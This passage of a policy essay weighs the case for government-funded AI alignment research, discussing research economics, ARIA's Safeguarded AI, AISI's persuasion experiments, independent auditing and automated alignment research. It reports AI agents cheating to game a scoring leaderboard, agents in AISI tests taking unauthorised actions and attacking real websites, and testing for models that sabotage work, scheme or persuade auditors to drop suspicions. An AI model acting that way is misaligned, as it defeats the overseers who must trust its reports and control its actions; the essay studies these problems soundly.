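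Compulsion can also change what companies record. If a company knows that a regulator may demand every memo about a failed safety method, its lawyers may advise staff to stop writing such memos. Lawmakers can respond by requiring companies to keep certain records. This works fairly well for logs of what models do, because companies need those anyway, but much less well for records of why a research team lost faith in an idea.

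## Questions that companies and universities leave alone

Legal access to a company's records doesn't ensure that anyone will study them. A lot of useful research requires neither state secrets nor legal powers, but goes undone because the people who could do it would gain too little. Economists have used this argument since the 1950s to explain why governments should pay for science. If it holds for alignment, it justifies much more government research than state secrets or legal powers do. But it doesn't apply to research that a charity is willing to do.

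### Why useful research goes undone

Richard Nelson, an American economist, argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that companies turn down basic research projects that would be worth more to society than they cost, because a company receives only part of the benefit. It can't predict which products will come out of the research, and many of the uses will be in industries where it sells nothing. Its competitors can also read the results once they are public.

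Let p be the probability that a project succeeds, V its value to everyone if it does, s the share of that value the company captures, and c the cost. Society gains if pV is greater than c, but the company gains only if spV is. Useful research goes undone when:

spV < c < pV

Suppose a project costs £10 million and has a one in five chance of producing benefits worth £100 million. The expected benefit is £20 million, twice the cost. But a company that captures 30 per cent of the benefits can expect only £6 million, so it would probably leave the project alone.

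Kenneth Arrow added to this in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Companies avoid risk, so they may reject research with a small chance of a large result even when the average return is good. Information is also hard to sell. A buyer can't judge what a discovery is worth until she has seen it, and by then she doesn't need to pay. Arrow concluded that private firms would spend too little on research, especially basic research.

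The share of the research's value that a company captures, s, varies a lot within alignment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer, came out of alignment research. Companies now use it because customers pay for chatbots that follow instructions. A company captures much less of the value of a proof about systems that don't exist yet. The share can even be negative, for instance if a study shows that the company's own model misleads people. A company might then refuse to do the research even if it cost nothing.

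This model predicts less safety research than companies publish. Many of their staff worry about AI for reasons unrelated to profit, and some safety papers help with recruitment or reputation. Google also has many different products, and Nelson expected such firms to do more basic research than others because they can use surprising results somewhere.

Universities exist partly to do what companies won't, but academic careers favour quick results. A doctoral student has a few years to publish enough papers to get a job, and a proof that takes six years, or fails, won't help her. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared two groups of accomplished American life scientists. One group had funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that supports people for years and tolerates early failure. The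 other had grants from the National Institutes of Health, a government agency, for particular projects with less room to fail. The first group produced far more papers that were highly cited, but the scientists weren't assigned to the groups at random, so the Howard Hughes institute may have picked better ones.

### What the published papers leave out

Researchers have tried to find neglected questions by mapping what others publish. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the words used in papers on AI safety with those in papers on AI ethics. Only the safety papers use terms for catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks, and most safety papers study the models themselves. The ethics papers focus much more on AI's current effects on workers and the environment.

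AI safety and AI ethics researchers have little contact with each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) puts the homophily of this literature, its tendency to form links only within one camp, at 83.1 per cent, with few papers connecting the two. Both groups could easily neglect a question such as how the most advanced models affect the opinions of a whole population. Safety researchers have the models but mostly study machines, while ethics researchers study people but focus on harms that have already appeared.

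*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and found that 1,178, or one in eight, were about safety and reliability. It then compared the output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people use the models, such as bias. The research gaps it lists include health care, finance, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features.

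The best count of company research suggests that companies neglect their products' effects on people. It doesn't support the claim that they neglect alignment. But the count covers only published papers, so it misses research that companies keep private. It also leaves out nonprofits, government bodies and universities outside the United States, so a question that looks abandoned may be under study at Oxford, for example. The number of papers also doesn't show how many a subject needs, and a subject may have few because nobody can make progress on it.

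These maps also show little about long-horizon theory, because they put all alignment work in one category, from proofs to experiments on chatbots. Most of the evidence that companies neglect theory comes from people who have worked at them. Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that companies' safety efforts "tend to fall within a fairly narrow space of available strategies". He attributes this partly to groupthink and partly to companies doing work that needs the largest models, which they are best placed to do. Irving knows the companies well, but he wrote this while announcing a new organisation that will study what they leave out.

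### ARIA's bet on mathematical guarantees

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme, is probably the British government's largest investment in long-horizon theory for AI safety. Its designers began in early 2024 with an idea for using AI safely in places such as power grids.

An AI system would design a controller for the grid and supply a proof that the controller is safe. A "gatekeeper" program would check the proof and run the controller only if the proof is valid. This requires a mathematical model of the grid, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a certificate, which is a proof of that statement that a computer can check.

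One kind of certificate gives every state x of the grid a danger score, V(x), that meets these conditions:

- V(x) is never negative.
- V(x) is at least 1 in every dangerous state, such as a blackout.
- From any other state, the average score after the next step is no higher than V(x).

If the grid starts in state x₀, it follows that:

P(ever reaching a dangerous state) ≤ V(x₀)

Suppose the score starts at 0.001. If more than one run in a thousand reached a score of 1, the average over all runs would be higher than 0.001, but the last condition prevents the average from rising. So the chance of a blackout is at most one in a thousand. Finding a suitable V may take an AI system a long search, but checking one is much easier, so the operators don't have to trust the system that found it. This makes the method attractive if AI systems might be misaligned. The operators still have to trust the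 model of the grid, because the proof doesn't cover events that the model leaves out.

ARIA funded 22 projects on the underlying theory, mostly at British universities. The projects use some very abstract mathematics. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, they are meant to produce a single dissertation-length document that would define languages for describing systems, safety rules and proofs. A company seems unlikely to pay 22 teams for that.

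ARIA also planned to give a nonprofit £18 million to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, and it paid for teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. In 2025 it cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would now "come online soon by default". He thought most of the £18 million would pay for work that would happen without it. Public funders seldom admit this about their own plans, and ARIA deserves credit for acting on it.

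ARIA moved the money to its mathematical tools, where Dalrymple thought it would do more good. It then dropped a planned round of applications in areas such as energy and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and her revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that governments had become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper for powerful AI. She now describes the aim as letting AI agents write software, hardware designs and control systems that come with proofs of correctness. According to the plan, eight new projects will test this on targets that include the code on millions of Android devices.

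The programme has more plans than results so far. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their work, but ARIA doesn't report any critical system being run by an AI under a mathematical guarantee. The new direction also has less to do with alignment. A firewall that provably has no holes can keep out a hostile AI agent, but it doesn't make the agent honest. Ammann acknowledges that how much the programme can get out of AI agents will depend on their alignment.

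Safeguarded AI is therefore weak evidence that governments are more patient than other funders. It started in mid-2024, changed course twice within two years and will end in 2027, so it will last about as long as a British doctorate. The changes may well have been right, but they suggest that a fast-moving field makes long projects difficult for governments too. The theory did need a funder, and a government paid for it, but a large donor could have afforded the same £59 million, and ARIA itself wanted a nonprofit to do the machine learning.

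### How well AI can change people's minds

AISI has a stronger claim in research on how AI affects people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes three experiments by researchers from AISI and four universities. In the experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, most of which were told to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured the effect by comparing participants' opinions afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, with those of a control group.

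The results went against some common fears. Giving a model personal information about its listener increased the shift in opinion by less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. How people used the model mattered more. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

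The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. The team checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

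A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI models were more persuasive than every group, even though the debaters chose the issues, got paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

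| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours using a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. The last row compares them only with the AI models in the same experiment, so its two figures don't add up to the same total as those in the other rows.

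The AI models seem to have won mainly by writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models only tied with the coached debaters. These limits cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and people were very bad at noticing when a persuader made inaccurate ones.

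The researchers then tested whether AI could persuade people to give money away. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

Most of these effects had worn off when the team contacted people again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the political conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to a long text conversation with a stranger, which few voters would do. A single conversation with a chatbot probably won't decide how anybody votes, although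 repeated ones might do more.

This research bears on alignment because people supervise AI systems partly by reading what the systems write. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, a model with aims of its own might persuade its auditors to drop a correct suspicion. But their experiments measured political opinions and small donations, and none of the participants were auditing a model. The work is mostly about how AI affects society, with some lessons for oversight.

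### Why a company might not have run these experiments

A company has reasons to avoid such a study. It would have to test its competitors' models alongside its own, and readers would distrust the ranking. It might have to announce that its model can change voters' minds with false claims. It would also have to train models to be more persuasive, which would look bad if the work leaked. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities that its main safety framework tracks, and said it would handle the risk through other policies.

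But companies haven't ignored the question altogether. In 2024 Anthropic published an experiment in which short arguments by its best model persuaded readers about as well as those by human writers. University researchers have done more. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, found that conversations with AI could shift people's preferences between candidates. Two researchers worked on both that study and AISI's, so the studies weren't fully independent, but people outside AISI were clearly studying the question at almost the same time.

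AISI's contribution was therefore mostly the size of the experiments, which let researchers compare 19 models and many techniques at once. The experiments may not have cost very much. If AISI paid its 76,977 participants £12 an hour, the rate in the later experiments, and each spent 20 minutes on the task, the payments would have come to about £300,000. The staff and computing power would have cost more, but a foundation could still have paid for it all.

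AISI's involvement also made the work harder to check. Its policy forbids sharing transcripts with outsiders, because the transcripts contain personal data and could help someone train a persuasive model. For the second set of experiments, the researchers released their data and code but only 24 example conversations. Other scientists can rerun the statistical analysis, but they can't read most of what the models wrote. The reasons for the policy are good, so a university might have faced similar limits.

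### Checks by someone with no stake in the result

Companies study whether their own models misbehave, but they have trouble getting people to believe favorable results. A developer that reports no sign of sabotage in its new model may be telling the truth, but it would also profit from reporting this if it were false. The finding is more credible when it comes from someone who gains nothing either way.

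A field experiment in India shows that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect what they report. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes how Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and their colleagues changed this for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became far less likely to report a polluting factory as clean, and the factories then cut their pollution.

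AISI does something similar for AI models when it tests their behaviour before release. Its researchers give a model a realistic job, such as assisting with research at an AI company, and watch whether it sabotages the work or tries to get around its overseers. In August 2026 AISI published a report on 122 test runs in which AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised. The report is better evidence of how agents go wrong than of how often, because the frequency depends on which tasks the testers choose. But a company that published 122 failures of its own models would help its competitors, and if it published none, outsiders couldn't tell whether there were any.

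Nonprofits and other private groups already do this kind of work. METR, one of the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack, tests how long and difficult a task a model can complete alone, and has reviewed developers' own reports on risk. Apollo Research, based in London, is known for testing whether models scheme against their developers. These groups have sometimes published unwelcome findings about the companies that gave them access. The auditors in Gujarat were private firms too, and they became more honest because someone other than the companies they audited chose and paid them. A well-designed fund could do the same for AI auditors without a government employing any of them.

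It is also hard to find anyone with no stake. METR has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs them to provide models. Some donors to AI safety research have money in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor, led an early investment round in Anthropic. The British government has partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and wants AI companies to invest in Britain, so its ministers may not welcome every finding. But these groups have different conflicts of interest, so a result that AISI and METR both reach is more convincing than one from either alone. That is a good reason to have a government tester even if nonprofits are just as competent.

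### Irving's move to a nonprofit

Irving still seemed to believe in government research when he left AISI in 2026 to start a nonprofit. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, that AISI had been his favourite job, and that he would stay on as an adviser. He also urged experienced researchers to apply for his old position.

He also changed his mind about where technical safety work can be done. When he left DeepMind in 2023, he thought most of the technical safety work he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which had the largest models, and that he was giving it up to advise on policy. He now calls this "a bad take", because independent researchers can do much more than he had realised. Some research is best done inside a company, such as experiments that need full access to the newest model, but he thinks people there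 tend to assume this is true of all safety research. He was already worried about the companies' incentives in 2024, when he told TIME for a profile that even if they want to put safety ahead of economic pressure, "they are not in a position where that's easy to do."

Irving also writes that some of AISI's work is good because AISI is part of the government, and some is good because AISI is an independent organisation full of talented people. The second kind could move to a nonprofit without losing much, and in 2026 some of it did. Irving founded the nonprofit with two members of AISI's alignment team and four people from Timaeus, a small research group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. More of AISI's alignment researchers were due to follow.

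The founders of Resolution, which they first called Sequent, argue in their founding post that companies' methods are mostly reactive and give no principled way to know when they will fail. They want to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once, each of which could fail. One is to prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance that a training method produces unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training continues. Nobody has proved this for neural networks, and the founders don't expect to. They hope instead to bring real training close enough to the assumptions for the proofs to be informative.

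The founders considered joining a company but decided against it. They believe that safety research inside companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that urgent work on current models would pull them away from their own research. They also want to be free to raise the alarm if they find that alignment is harder than people hope, because "it is easier to be loud from the outside." Government employees might also find it hard to speak out, although AISI's directors did so in their letter in November.

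Resolution seriously challenges the idea that neglected theoretical research needs a state. Its founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years and hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, then perhaps ten times as much. The initial sum would exceed AISI's entire annual budget, which covers far more than alignment. If they raise the money, donors will be funding the kind of work that AISI's alignment agenda describes.

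However, the state helped bring the nonprofit about. Its founders say that one of their main reasons for joining forces was having worked together while one group was at AISI and the other at Timaeus. The British government had given some of them a few years to work on questions that companies were ignoring, and had helped them meet the others. This looks like what economists who study research grants call behavioural additionality. But AISI also lost its chief scientist and part of a small team, so Resolution's gain partly displaces government research. The founders admit that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may be competing with everyone else for them. They don't plan to train people early in their careers, which leaves that job for universities and governments.

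### Company money in a government fund

AISI also pays other people to study neglected questions through a grant programme, the Alignment Project. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from February 2026, puts the fund at more than £27 million and announces the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business among the other backers, along with charities and public bodies.

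This complicates the market-failure argument that companies won't pay for research their competitors can use. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told Computer Weekly that no single organisation could solve the hardest problems and that independent teams needed to test different approaches. Sharing the cost is a sensible response to Nelson's problem. If five companies each gain 20 per cent of a project's value, none may want to pay for it alone, but all five may be willing to pay together. Governments are well placed to organise such a fund because they don't compete with the contributors, although a charity could also do it.

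AISI tests models made by some of the companies that support its fund, so it has a potential conflict of interest. The drug industry gives good reason to take this seriously. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review of many comparisons of medical studies, found that studies sponsored by a treatment's maker were about 27 per cent more likely to report that it worked, even though their methods scored no worse on the usual measures of quality.

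The risk in the Alignment Project is smaller, because most of its grants don't end in a verdict on a contributor's product. A mathematician who proves something about honest training has no reason to flatter OpenAI. The fund also has many backers and an expert advisory board that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Contributors' money is more likely to affect which questions AISI asks. Staff who want OpenAI to contribute again might hesitate to fund a study of how its products affect lonely users, and nobody outside would notice a grant that AISI never offered. AISI could reduce this risk by publishing how it chooses projects and keeping contributors out of the decisions.

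Still, AISI could replace £5.6 million much more easily than access to unreleased models, which companies also provide voluntarily, so the access is a bigger concern for its independence than the money. University researchers face the same problem. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* reports that Nvidia will give British researchers $50 million worth of computing power a year for five years, partly for groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every major developer and would lose a lot of money if safety researchers persuaded governments to slow AI down.

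### What the state still offers

If nonprofits can do the theory, the experiments and the testing, the state's remaining advantages might be size, permanence and standing with other governments. Size is the weakest of these. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, ministers announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026, nearly twice its present annual budget. Few charities could match that, but Resolution is trying to raise a similar amount, and the persuasion experiments probably cost far less.

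Permanence seems a more promising reason for states to do this research. A public body doesn't depend on one rich person's interest, which matters most for studies that follow people over many years. AISI's researchers could contact participants again after ten months, but if AI changes people's opinions or habits slowly, somebody will have to measure them for a decade, as public health bodies do with diet and smoking. Companies won't do this, and few donors would promise to. But governments have not been very steady on AI so far. ARIA rewrote its programme within two years, the American center lost several directors in one year, and AISI's alignment team shrank when its leaders left. A government could provide this permanence by giving a long study its own protected budget, but neither Britain nor the United States has done so for the effects of AI.

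Of a government's advantages, its standing would be the hardest for a nonprofit to copy. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving stressed that coordination was important and under-resourced. After leaving AISI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that working in government had brought him close to national security experts and policymakers, and that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. AISI's staff would present their own research abroad along with results from groups such as METR and Apollo, and in his experience foreign officials took the combination more seriously than they would have taken those groups alone.

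In that example, outside groups had already done some of the research, and the state's contribution was to get officials to act on it. AISI can do this only if its staff can tell sound results from weak ones, which probably requires them to do some research of their own. Irving similarly suggests that newer institutes in other countries do enough research to build expertise, but he thinks most of them shouldn't try to test everything themselves.

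## The objection that government teams duplicate better-funded work

Government researchers who want to be able to judge other people's work will sometimes repeat what a company has already done. Critics argue that publicly funded teams waste money and, worse, slow alignment research down. Frontier developers have more computing power, pay their researchers more and see new models first, so critics expect them to reach most results in alignment before a government team does. In their view, a government team that comes second adds nothing, and it has hired scarce researchers who would have got further at a company.

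### Who makes the objection

Few people have published this argument in full under their own names. The newspaper Eastern Eye reported that when Sunak announced the institute in 2023, unnamed critics said it might duplicate work that technology companies were already doing. The MPs who have criticised AISI mostly wanted it to have more power over companies, which is a different complaint. The best versions of the objection come from people who support public work on AI safety.

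In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned that a large international project on AI safety, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, could pull safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Researchers who work close to those systems may understand them better, and companies need safety experts on their own staff. Ho and colleagues also doubted that companies would give the project enough access, since its members might copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. They didn't reject the idea, because they thought the project's reputation and resources might attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. Five of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew the advantages of research inside a company, but their employers also stood to lose staff to such a project.

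Cavanaugh and Camilleri oppose AISI becoming a research funder because they worry this would overstretch its staff, whom they call "its most critical asset". They don't object to government research as such, and would rather AISI helped British AI-testing firms grow and joined ARIA in one or two "big bets", such as tools for identifying AI agents and tracing what they do.

Even some of the institutes' defenders don't fully answer the objection. Early in 2025, government cost-cutting threatened the jobs of nearly everyone at the US AI Safety Institute. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, called for the government to keep the institute and increase its funding. Ball thinks measuring catastrophic risks is obviously a job for government. But he argues only about measurement, so a reader could agree with him and still think governments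 should leave alignment research to companies.

### What a government team has less of

The gap is easiest to see in computing power. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in 2025 as Britain's most powerful computer, has about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips and serves researchers across the country. That year Colossus, a data centre where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its models, had about 200,000.

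A company's alignment team gets only part of the company's computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the company had never kept the promise and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. A fair comparison would set AISI's computing power beside what a company's safety researchers actually receive, but companies don't publish that figure or what they spend on alignment.

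AI companies pay far more than AISI. AISI staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to The Indian Express, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. A $2 million package is about ten times that maximum. Much of the difference comes from company shares. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion.

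Low pay limits who can join and how long they stay. Some staff describe their time at AISI as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave, and a proof about honest training may take longer than that. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider it a success that AISI has still attracted top technical people. If the displacement argument is right, however, this success makes the problem worse, because companies lose more when AISI hires better people.

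Later access to models puts government teams at a disadvantage even without political interference like the White House's in 2026. AISI usually receives a model shortly before release, when the company has already done most of the alignment training. AISI's researchers can test the result, but they can't try a different kind of training on the unfinished model. Having a second team run dangerous tests also creates more chances for accidents. In July 2026, as Eastern Eye reports, AI agents in AISI's tests attacked real websites after staff had given them unrestricted internet access without close supervision. AISI had to suspend further testing of Anthropic's Mythos.

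The last problem is that few people can do this work. Stephen McAleese estimated, from a count of staff at AI safety organisations, that about 600 people worldwide were doing technical AI safety research full-time in 2025. If he is roughly right, a government that hires 20 of them takes about 3 per cent of the total. Ho and colleagues suggest that companies' researchers could hold a second post at the public project or advise it. This might work for a team that only does alignment research, but it would be awkward at AISI, which also has to judge those companies' models. Ho and colleagues also worry about moving people out of companies, but how much this matters depends on how much of the research has to happen inside companies. Irving now thinks less of it does than he once thought.

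### Alignment research by AI agents

Companies can now add AI agents to their human researchers, which gives the objection a new form. If a company can run thousands of these agents, employing ten researchers in a government office looks like a poor investment. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that retrains models to reduce safety failures with very little human help. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude looked for ways to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one.

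The most detailed evidence so far comes from a study that Anthropic published in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix. They included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking, where a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

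1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. It proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring program checked the code, mainly to make sure that the agent wasn't using test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent used the method to train a small open model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip.
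5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result on a shared leaderboard.

Each problem had three to five public tests. On each test, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if performance on even one test does not improve. The scoring program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. On all ten problems, the top method also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

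For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety and gave each up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, which the research team turned into code and tested. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Over 30 runs of each kind, agents did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a human idea.

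The comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The agents could see their scores and try again, and they made about 150 scored attempts at each problem, while the humans never learned how their ideas had done. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. In Anthropic's summary, Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and humans closed 20 per cent, but the first figure is for the best methods the agents found and the second is the average of six people's proposals. According to the same summary, Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

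The study also covers only problems that researchers already know how to measure. The first version, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized". Some failures may have no test because they are very rare or appear only in stronger models, and an agent can't improve its score on those. People can't easily check an agent's work on them either. Aleksandr Bowkis, Irving and two colleagues argued in May 2026 that this makes automated alignment research dangerous, because the agents' mistakes could pass unnoticed.

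The experiment that best supports the objection used a model that only Anthropic could have had. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early copy of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72 per cent. The experiment shows what a team can try when it has the unfinished model. It doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace a company's alignment training, because Sonnet 5 was working to raise its score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

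Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for a government. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, and all ten problems together cost less than $10,000. Training the study's 1,601 methods needed about 800 hours of chip time, which anyone can rent for a few thousand dollars, though scoring them would cost more. AISI's top salary would pay for five or six agents running day and night for a year. Anthropic has released the software that runs them.

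Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. Each attempt to fix those failures would need many long runs, so costs could rise quickly. Companies may also be running far larger unpublished experiments. But a government that wanted to repeat the published work would be limited by its lack of access to unfinished models and the newest agents long before it ran out of money.

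### What public money does to other research

Economists have studied for decades whether public research spending adds to private research or replaces it. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that most research spending goes to salaries. The number of scientists grows slowly because training takes years. When a government spends more, employers therefore compete for mostly the same people, and some of the money raises their pay.

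Suppose total spending on researchers rises by g per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in pay brings in another ε per cent of researchers. Then for small changes:

increase in researchers ≈ g × ε / (1 + ε)

If spending rises by 10 per cent and ε is 0.5, the number of researchers rises by about 3.3 per cent, and the rest of the money goes on higher pay.

Goolsbee found this effect in American wage data. Public research spending significantly raised the pay of physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often worked on defence. Civil and mining engineers, who mostly didn't, saw no comparable rise, so a general boom in engineering probably wasn't the cause. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research public money buys may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Companies that received no public money also had to pay more for scientists, which discouraged their research.

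Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found instead that public funding increased private research, using data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. Cause is hard to establish because governments may fund industries that are about to grow anyway. They therefore used changes in defence research, which depend largely on military needs, to predict how much public money each industry would receive. In a 2019 version of the paper, they estimated that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry by about 4 per cent. They also found that companies had hired more research staff, so higher pay didn't explain the increase.

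Experienced people are scarce in alignment, as they were in Goolsbee's case. But AISI pays far less than the companies do, so competition among the companies, not AISI, is driving up researchers' salaries. When AISI hires a researcher from a company, the company loses that person's work, and wages don't reflect that loss.

In the research that Moretti and colleagues studied, much of the public money went to companies, which could use it to build laboratories and train engineers for later projects. AISI spends most of its money on its own work, so it can encourage private research mainly by giving companies something useful, such as Inspect, its free software for testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect. Petri, the automated audit in Anthropic's August study, is also built on it. A company could have written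 similar software, but because AISI released Inspect, several groups didn't have to write their own.

Neither estimate applies directly to alignment, which is a tiny field compared with defence. Goolsbee's warning matters most when a government recruits existing safety researchers. The more hopeful result is a better guide when a government publishes tools that others can use or brings new people into the field.

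### Checking other people's results

In science, repeating a study can be valuable because the first result may be wrong, but the objection treats a repeated result as worthless. In 2015 a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published experiments. Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the repeats found one.

Suppose that 30 per cent of proposed safety methods really work. An experiment gives a positive result for 80 per cent of the methods that work and for 10 per cent of those that don't. After one positive result, the chance that a method works is:

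0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77 per cent

A positive result from a second, independent experiment raises the chance to about 96 per cent. But if the second team uses the same flawed test, it may repeat the first team's mistake, and the chance stays close to 77 per cent.

In Anthropic's August study, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, which can produce a misleading result. A team that ran the winning methods on new tests could find out how much of the methods' success was luck.

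A government team is reasonably well placed to check methods even with fewer chips and lower pay, because checking a method usually takes far fewer resources than finding it. The agents needed about 150 attempts to find each winning method, but a second team has to test only the winner. Companies have little reason to check their rivals' methods, and academics get less credit for confirming a result than for discovering one. But nonprofits could check methods too.

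### Several attempts at the same problem

Duplication can also make sense before anyone has a result. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the US Air Force, Richard Nelson (1959) recommended developing several competing designs at once when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force tests all its prototypes at the same time and finishes a good one if there is one.

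| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|
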